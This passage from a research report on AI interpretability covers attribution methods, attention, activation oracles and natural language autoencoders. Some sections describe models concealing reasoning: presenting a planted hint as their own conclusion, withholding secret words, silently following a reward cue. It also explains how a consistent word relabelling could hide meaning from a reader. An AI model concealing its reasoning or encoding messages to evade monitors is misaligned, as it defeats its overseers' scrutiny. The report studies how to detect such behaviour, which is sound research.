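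A task that one model can do only with written reasoning may not require it of another. Most of the models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did. Dhoot and colleagues conclude that developers have to determine which tasks require written reasoning for each model. The set of such tasks is also likely to change. OpenAI found that models improve at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give models more control over what their reasoning contains.

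The models in Dhoot and colleagues' tests often wrote out their steps even when they didn't need to. That is encouraging for now, but nothing forces them to do it, so further training could remove the habit. The open model OLMo-3 shows how much a stage of training can matter. After learning from example solutions, it often wrote openly that it was deferring to the answer planted as a hint. After the next stage, which trained it on comparisons between better and worse responses, it followed hints less often but was more likely to present the hinted answer as its own conclusion.

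Steps that look honest can still be unnecessary. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing long after their answer is fixed. A reader has no obvious way to tell which steps in such a text contributed to the answer.

### Whether explanations should aim to convince

Researchers often evaluate explanations by their plausibility. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. Jin and colleagues recommend against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanations, even ones that are already reasonably faithful.

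Their main concern is convincing explanations of wrong answers. Suppose an AI makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right. Its explanations convince a user 90% of the time, whether or not the prediction is right, and the user reverses any prediction whose explanation is unconvincing. The user accepts 72 of the right predictions, reverses the other 8, and corrects only 2 of the 20 mistakes. This leaves 74 right answers, fewer than the AI got alone.

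If the explanations instead convince the user of 95% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones, the user keeps 76 right predictions and corrects 12 mistakes, for a score of 88. The user benefits from the difference in how convincing the explanations are for right and wrong predictions. Making all the explanations more convincing does not increase that difference and may reduce it.

Jin and colleagues would therefore accept plausibility as an intermediate measure if it tracks something useful, such as whether the prediction is right. But the imaginary program that highlights words when its prediction is right and punctuation when it is wrong would meet that condition. An explanation can help users decide well without showing how the model works, so researchers have to test for both.

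Other researchers insist that people must be able to use an explanation. Agarwal and colleagues cite Liao and Vaughan's view that a good explanation should be relatively faithful, understandable to its user, and useful for the user's purpose. A complete list of the neurons behind a single word could be entirely faithful and still be unusable. Agarwal and colleagues think that the right balance between these qualities depends on the application, and that faithfulness matters most where an error could be serious, as when a doctor relies on an explanation to choose a treatment.

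Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate being understandable from being convincing. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia because of a hospital's logo in the corner of an X-ray. "It relied on the logo" is easy to understand, but no doctor would accept it as a reason for the diagnosis. If developers had tuned the explanation method for plausibility, it might point to the lungs instead and hide the fault. Plausibility and faithfulness don't have to conflict, though. In the tests by DeYoung and colleagues, LIME led on both agreement with people and comprehensiveness for two of the seven tasks.

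User studies show that persuasive explanations can mislead people, but don't always. Jin and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 47 law students, in which misleading explanations increased trust in an unfair model for bail decisions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) found a less straightforward effect when they tested what they call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but are unrelated to the prediction.

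In one study, 80 people guessed whether each of ten past Eurovision songs had finished first or last, using its lyrics and a short clip. They then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their answers. The researchers had made up these predictions so that half were wrong. Half of the participants also saw explanations, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of each song.

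| Measure | Predictions only | With bogus explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI against their own guess at least once | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Average share of disagreements in which they followed it | 8% | 8% |
| Median trust reported afterwards, from −2 to 2 | −0.55 | −0.22 |

People who saw bogus explanations reported more trust in the AI, but they were no more likely to change their answers to follow it, and they rated its chances of predicting the next winner slightly lower. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations increased trust.

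None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. Before they saw any predictions, the group with explanations had spent longer on their first guesses and got more of them right, so they may have had better reasons to keep their answers. Committing to a guess first may have made everyone harder to persuade.

The participants were bad at spotting that the explanations were bogus. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, and nobody pointed out that the researchers had said the AI knew only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

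## Scoring which inputs mattered

An attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. It might give the word "dull" most of the credit for a negative verdict on a film, or highlight the pixels that led a network to label a photograph "wolf". Attributions are popular because people can use them without interpreting the network's activations, and they have exposed faults in models.

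Tests since 2018 have found problems with attribution methods. Some methods gave nearly the same picture after researchers erased everything the network had learned, and different methods often disagree about the same prediction. Even when an attribution is correct, models that follow quite different rules can produce the same one.

### Gradient saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, looked for the pixels that need to change least to affect a network's output most. If S is the network's score for "dog", then

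saliency of pixel i = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

Training uses the same calculation to find how the loss responds to each weight. Here the weights stay fixed, and a single backward pass finds how S responds to every pixel in the image. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, each with its own saliency, and the map shows the largest of the three.

A gradient describes only very small changes, which can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input:

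f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the saliency is zero too, even though x alone determines the output.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to compare the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline x′.
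2. Create a series of inputs between the baseline and the real input x, such as copies of a photograph that gradually brighten from black. Between 20 and 300 are usually enough.
3. Compute the gradient for each one and take the average.
4. Multiply each pixel's average gradient by the difference between its real value and its baseline value.

In symbols,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

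In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output. Integrated gradients always add up to the change in output, a property called completeness.

The scores depend on the baseline. A pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero, so with a black baseline, a panda's black patches get no credit even if the network relies on them.

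Sundararajan and colleagues proved that their method, integrated gradients, is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike among methods that add up gradients along a single path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so they don't show that integrated gradients is the one correct method.

### LIME

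LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the model's predictions. To explain a prediction about a text, it works as follows:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with a random set of words removed.
2. Record the model's prediction f(z) for each copy z.
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
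4. Fit a simple model g, which just adds up one coefficient for each word present, by minimising

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

The simple model can use only a few words, and each word's coefficient is its score. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of removing words.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no particular patch is responsible, so scores for patches can't explain the label. If the model's behaviour is highly nonlinear even near the input, no simple sum will describe it well. They considered LIME fairly robust to the randomness of the copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty this sampling introduces.

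### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to a model's features, which here means the parts of its input. The features join one at a time, each gets credit for the change it causes, and its score is the average over every possible order:

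φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i. f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only these scores meet all three of the following conditions. The scores plus the model's average output must equal its output for the input being explained. A missing feature must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features, that feature's score must not fall.

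Exact scores take a lot of computation, since 30 words have more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates them by fitting LIME's simple model with a different set of weights. Most models can't accept an input with features missing, so SHAP averages the output over values that the missing features might have. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, which can create unrealistic cases, such as a six-year-old with a mortgage.

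### Two rules with the same scores

Suppose a model has two inputs, both equal to 1, and the baseline for each is 0. Under one rule, the output is 1 only if both inputs are on. Under the other, it is 1 if either is on. The table shows how much credit each input gets:

| Order | Both must be on: x₁, x₂ | Either may be on: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ joins first | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| x₂ joins first | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
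| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The scores are identical, but turning off one input drops the output to 0 under the first rule and changes nothing under the second. The scores divide the credit correctly in both cases, but they don't show how the model combined its inputs.

Removing one input at a time does tell the rules apart, since each input scores 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second. But a reader who saw two zeros might conclude that neither input mattered. Comprehensiveness had the same problem with the review that was both "dull" and "stale".

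Methods can also divide the credit differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it alone limits the output, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

### Maps that survive a random network

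*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a saliency map can outline the object in an image without being a good explanation. Researchers had until then judged these maps largely by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of an image classifier, Inception v3, with random ones, block by block from the output end, until nothing it had learned remained. They compared the maps at each stage with those from the original model.

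Simple gradient maps differed between a trained network and a random one, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same, so they can't help anyone find a fault in the trained network.

Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, because the formula multiplies the gradients by the image. But the signs of the scores changed unpredictably almost immediately, and the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero. So the scores did depend on the network, though someone looking at the picture could easily have missed the difference.

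In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had learned nothing general about what the images showed, yet several methods still produced maps that traced the objects well enough to be mistaken for explanations. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using a network, did the same.

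*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task. Its tests used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. When an image contains only one object, a trained and a random network may give similar maps because there is little else to highlight. So guided backpropagation may be useful for some tasks, but the original warning about judging maps by eye still holds.

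### The argument over attention

Many language models of the 2010s made predictions from an average of the words' activations, weighted by attention. The weights therefore seemed to show how much each word mattered, without a separate attribution method. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether the words with large weights were responsible for the prediction.

The attention weights agreed only loosely with other measures of each word's importance. On film reviews, their rank correlation was 0.37 with gradient scores and about 0.3 with the effect of deleting each word. Jain and Wallace then looked for different weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the model's attention had picked out "waste". When they moved the attention to "was", the output stayed at 0.01, which meant "negative".

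This could happen because the models were recurrent networks, in which the activation for each word also contains information about the words around it. In simpler models that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradient scores on the same reviews was about 0.65.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand for each text, while a real network computes them using parts that are trained together with the rest of the network. They also found that attention hardly mattered for some of the tasks, so changing the weights on those tasks proves little. On one set of news articles, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) only from 0.964 to 0.960.

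For a fairer test, they trained complete networks to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, although the attention could not move as far as it had in Jain and Wallace's search. They then gave each set of weights to a simple network that looks at every word on its own:

| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Diabetes records | Anaemia records |
|---|---|---|---|
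| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Original network | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.700 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The figures are F1 scores. The original weights beat equal weights on every task, so they pick out informative words. The alternative weights scored much lower on every task except anaemia. But a word can be informative about the right answer even if the original network didn't rely on it, so this is weak evidence of faithfulness.

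Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative attention weights exist, and say this should give pause to anyone looking for one true explanation in attention. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that the alternative models they trained had to repeat the original model's mistakes, which probably pushed them towards similar attention weights. If so, the experiment understates how much attention can vary.

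Evidence from a newer language model also counts against reading attention as an explanation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that told a model not to use a particular word. On the prompts that most strongly favored the word, average attention to it was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it did not. Attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Attention shows where a model can draw information from, but in this case it did not show how the model used that information.

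### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method scored a past bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another scored it as a reason against.

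The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients. On news articles, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words held the same position in both lists. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of their top patches. But the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

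We should expect some disagreement because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while integrated gradients accounts for the whole difference from a baseline. But users read both as "what mattered". When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose, in 86% of the responses people described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to decide.

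*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. That would make the explanations less confusing but not more faithful. Methods can agree and still be uninformative, as the two rules with identical scores show.

### What complete scores cannot establish

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing for this purpose.

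Suppose a lender's model uses only income. Its approval probability is 0.1 at the baseline income of £20,000, rises to 0.9 at £50,000, and then falls steadily, passing 0.6 at £80,000. For an applicant who earns £80,000, completeness requires income to have a score of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A higher income would lower this applicant's approval probability, although the positive score seems to mean that it would help.

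The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, if the possible models are about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, any score for a feature is compatible with any behaviour near the input. Someone who uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours therefore faces the limit

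share of "yes" cases identified + share of "no" cases identified ≤ 1

in the worst case, and tossing a coin does equally well.

A worst case might never occur in practice, so they also tested trained networks on eight datasets. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

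Mistakes of this kind could have serious consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean some rules for admitting patients had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that values near zero do not justify this conclusion. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output.

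*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions if some features are correlated, and recommends scoring groups of features instead.

### Finding cues that should not matter

Attributions can still help someone decide what to check. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labeled online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the posts' headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these misleading words scored 69.0% on the websites but only 88.6% on the unseen posts, so anyone choosing by accuracy on those posts would have picked the classifier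 that did worse on the websites.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with LIME's highlights:

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

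No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Snow is also easy to recognise once a method highlights it.

These successes are consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' findings, because a suspicion can be worth testing even if it is unreliable. A researcher who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can replace the background and run the classifier again. The danger is in taking a low score as proof that a model ignores a cue.

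### Attribution for language models

Language models are also difficult to explain because they produce many words, each depending on the ones before. Gradient methods explain one number at a time, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes, so a user has to choose which part of the response to explain. The amount of computation matters too, and *ABLE* (2026) scores each word of a question by multiplying its input vector by the gradient partly because this takes only one forward and one backward pass per question.

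If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the prompt may affect the answer mainly through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore traces influence from the answer back through the generated text to the prompt. Its graphs connect pieces of text, unlike Anthropic's, which connect features inside the model. On two models with 8 billion weights, this method beat scoring the prompt directly in all 40 tests of faithfulness, by an average of 11%. The tests alter the prompt, so they share the weaknesses of other tests that give a model unnatural text.

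Deleting part of a prompt can also have little effect because the model can produce the answer from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that this limited its comprehensiveness scores, since models could still write plausible text without the relevant sentences.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticizes both main families of methods, because gradients describe changes much smaller than the ones people want to know about, and deleting words creates the unfamiliar inputs that Hase and colleagues warned about. It proposes a remedy similar to theirs.

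Researchers can apply the same methods to features inside a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 sparse autoencoder features, then steered a model with each feature to measure its effect. The size of the scores correlated with the size of the effects at about 0.26 to 0.28. The signs of the scores did not predict the direction of the effects, although the weights of a simple linear probe predicted it moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41. The SHAP scores could help someone decide which features to examine first, but not predict what changing a feature would do.

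### Why the scores do not translate a code

Better scores would still not explain a learned code. Sundararajan and colleagues require a method to give identical scores to any two networks that compute the same function, however differently they work inside. This makes sense for dividing credit among inputs, because accidents of training should not affect the result. But it also means the scores can't distinguish two internal codes that produce the same outputs. If one network added numbers by carrying the 1 and another used Claude's two parallel paths, they would get the same scores as long as they always gave the same answers.

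The limit also applies to messages between agents. Suppose a sender sees a red square and sends the symbol C, and Shapley values give half the credit to "red" and half to "square". C could mean either "red and square" or "red or square". To find out which, someone would have to show the sender a blue square and see whether it still sends C.

Scoring inputs helps explain a system only if people can name the parts of the input, and the individual numbers in a vector message usually have no such names.

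## Training a model to describe activations in sentences

The numbers in an activation aren't labeled, but a language model can learn to take an activation as input and describe it in sentences. Some researchers train such a model on questions whose answers they already know. Others score its descriptions by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the text alone.

Both approaches have uncovered information that a model kept out of its answers, but both also produce invented details. The score used in training by reconstruction does not depend on whether the text is true or even readable, so the descriptions stay in English mainly because the training starts from English.

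### Learning from questions with known answers

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) is named after its task, answering open-ended questions about activations. The main difficulty is training data, because nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions. To get activations they could describe correctly, Pan and colleagues gave a model a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. Another language model wrote questions about the first model's behaviour, along with the correct answers. A decoder, itself a language model, then learned to produce those answers from the activations.

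Some of the recorded activations came only from the conversation and not from the instruction. The decoder then had to detect the instruction's effects on later activations, because it could not reread the instruction itself. It did better than competitive probes on tasks such as uncovering hidden instructions.

Earlier methods gave activations to language models that had never learned to read them. LatentQA trains its language model, the decoder, to read them, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists generalisation as an open problem. A decoder that has learned to recognise pirates may not be able to read activations from a very different situation.

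### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to solve this with more varied training. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model under study, which they trained further to answer questions about activations. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation, and a question. At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation to the oracle's own:

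h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here v is the activation from the model under study, h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder in an early layer, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers enter the oracle with similar lengths.

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
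| Predict nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before this point? |
| Classify a text | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Describe the effect of a hidden instruction | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |

Nobody has to label the examples for predicting nearby text, because the text itself supplies the answers.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that withhold information. One test used 20 altered versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each of which gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The researchers asked each version for its word, recorded the activations as it responded without revealing the word, and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word did not appear in the prompt, and the oracle had never trained on activations from these altered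 versions.

In another test, models followed secret instructions given in encoded form. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Using prompts to trick the model into revealing the instruction worked better than either.

The score for secret words depended heavily on which activations the oracle received. An oracle trained only on hidden instructions found 4.4% of the words when given the activations of the whole prompt, but 21.6% when given only the activation where the assistant's reply begins. Someone investigating a real secret would not know the answer, so they could not tell which activations worked best.

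An oracle can also answer questions correctly by reconstructing the text around an activation, without learning anything about the model's computation. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the invented biographies of 100 people. They recorded activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. On three open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The models themselves answered more than 80% of these questions correctly. The oracles therefore recovered some knowledge that was not in the prompt, but only a small part of it.

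### Why the answers are often vague or invented

Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so an oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence for one. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute many vague and invented answers to the LatentQA questions used in training. They think the activations often don't contain the answers to these questions in a form the oracle could retrieve. Training on such questions rewards plausible guesses and generic replies. A generic reply such as "The model is working through a calculation" is rarely wrong but tells a researcher very little.

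Bauer and colleagues built a new set of questions from models' written reasoning. A language model split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausible to answer from its activations. On a scale where 0 means guessing, the new questions raised the oracle's average score from 0.24 to 0.31. Other changes, such as supplying activations from five layers instead of one, raised it to 0.44. The answers became more specific, but Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and report that the oracles still often make things up.

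An oracle sometimes picks up information that its answer doesn't reveal. When Bauer and colleagues asked an earlier oracle whether a model was telling its user what the user wanted to hear, the oracle was right half the time, no better than chance. Oracles based on this family of models tend to answer "No" to everything. But this oracle gave "Yes" a relatively higher score when the model was deferring to the user in this way. Ranking the cases by that score put a deferring case above a non-deferring one 83% of the time.

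Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly can filter out many made-up answers. In the secret-word test, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Only 19.4% of cases passed this filter, and 94.3% of those were right. The filter therefore discarded more than half of the right answers along with nearly all the wrong ones.

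Anthropic describes how an oracle could attribute its own inference to the model it is describing. Suppose a model's activations represent several clues that its user is Irish, but not the conclusion. An oracle could combine the clues itself and report that the model had drawn that conclusion. The report would be wrong about the model even though the user is Irish, and better questions may not prevent this error. An oracle also answers only the questions that people think to ask.

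### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of the verbalizer and reconstructor described at the start of this report, both made from copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use them as follows:

1. The model under study reads a text. The researchers record its activation at one token, in a middle or late layer, and scale it to length 1.
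2. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in the place of one token. It writes four or five short passages, which come to less than 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only this description. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one that produced the activation.
4. A final adjustment, also learned, turns the reconstructor's last activation into an estimate of the original. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the two would otherwise differ because the reconstructor has read a description inside a prompt, not the original text.

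The loss is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the estimate ĥ:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always predicts h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For example, if predicting h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

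An ordinary language model hasn't been trained to take a middle-layer activation in place of a token, so it responds with nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they train both modules on examples. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes a passage that has been cut off partway. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this training, the reconstructions usually explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

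To produce the summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompt Claude to describe both the content of the passage and what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where the text stops. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries' format, short paragraphs with bold headings, also persists through the later training. When a description sounds like a report of a model's thoughts, this is partly because Claude guessed what such a report should contain.

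The two modules then train together on new activations, without summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, much as the sender did in the game with the coloured shapes. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more probable.

According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the reward is the negative logarithm of the squared error. Suppose the verbalizer writes four descriptions of an activation from a story about a horse race:

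| Description | Squared error | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horse race | 0.2 | 1.61 | +0.69 |
| A sporting event | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0 |
| A farm animal | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0 |
| A recipe | 0.8 | 0.22 | −0.69 |

The description "a horse race" becomes more probable for this activation, and "a recipe" becomes less probable. Because the reward uses the logarithm of the error, halving the error adds 0.69 to the reward, however large the error was.

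The researchers also subtract a penalty when the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from their initial values. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Andreas and colleagues used to compare a listener's beliefs.

Reinforcement learning raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took more steps than the last. Others have since used the method on open models. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports a rise from 53% to about 78% over 800 steps. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same method to the smaller Qwen3-8B.

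Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, with a verbalizer, a reconstructor, a warm start and a penalty for drift. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed a related design in 2023.

### A sender and a receiver that happen to use English

The verbalizer and the reconstructor are a sender and a receiver, and their objective does not require readable messages. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained went up, even though both modules came from models that already wrote fluent English.

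Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that a reconstruction score can't detect a consistent change in what the words mean. Suppose someone swaps "horse" and "violin" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it rebuilds the activation. The reconstructions are exactly as good as before, but a person who takes the words at face value reads about violins when the activation stands for horses. The same argument works for any consistent relabelling that keeps different texts different, so no score, however high, can establish that the words have their ordinary meanings.

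Denamganaï also points out that training compares a reconstruction with only one activation, whereas in a game with candidates, a message must help the receiver tell the target from the alternatives. The verbalizer therefore never has to rule out a description that is close to the truth but false. For example, a description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty may still bring the reconstructor close to the original vector.

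The warm start works because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever already earns reward. After the warm start, the verbalizer writes English and the reconstructor can use it, so a garbled description would probably earn less than a sensible one. The penalty discourages moving away from that starting point. Neither measure checks whether a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably still produce an unreadable code, although they have not seen this happen in runs with a warm start.

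The verbalizer could also guess the original text and write it out instead of describing the activation, since the reconstructor could then recover the activation from that text. Descriptions sometimes quote the text word for word, but they can't reproduce all of it because the researchers use activations from texts longer than the 500-token limit on descriptions.

### Looking for codes hidden in the wording

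Readable text could still carry information beyond its meaning, in its word choice or the order of its points. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, then gave the new versions to the reconstructor. Each change on its own lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

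Two other changes worsened the reconstruction much more. One removed contradictions from the descriptions, and the other shortened them to two or three sentences. Both deleted information, so we would expect a worse reconstruction even without a hidden code.

These results are good evidence that the reconstructor does not depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are true. In the earlier example, the verbalizer writes about a storm to encode apples. A French translation would still describe a storm, and the reconstructor might still recover the apples. Only testing the descriptions' claims could reveal such a private code.

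### Changing a description to change the model

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should have a predictable effect on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 was completing. The first line ended with "grab it", and Claude normally ended the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit.

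The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They gave both versions to the reconstructor and subtracted one resulting vector from the other to get a direction Δ. They then added it to the model's activation at the line break:

new h = h + α ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house" instead. The change succeeded about half the time, and some of the other lines were barely coherent. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

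The edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not Claude had been planning a rhyme. In a second experiment, the researchers asked for an odd number, but a line in the prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, and a random direction had less effect. Because the edited words did not name the answer, this is better evidence than the rhyme edit that the description had captured something behind Claude's choice. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

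### Tracing behaviour to its cause

The descriptions have been most convincing when they led researchers to a cause they could confirm in another way. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and even before vodka came up in the user's message. In all five conversations studied, the descriptions repeatedly named the language of the later reply and rarely named any other.

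The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

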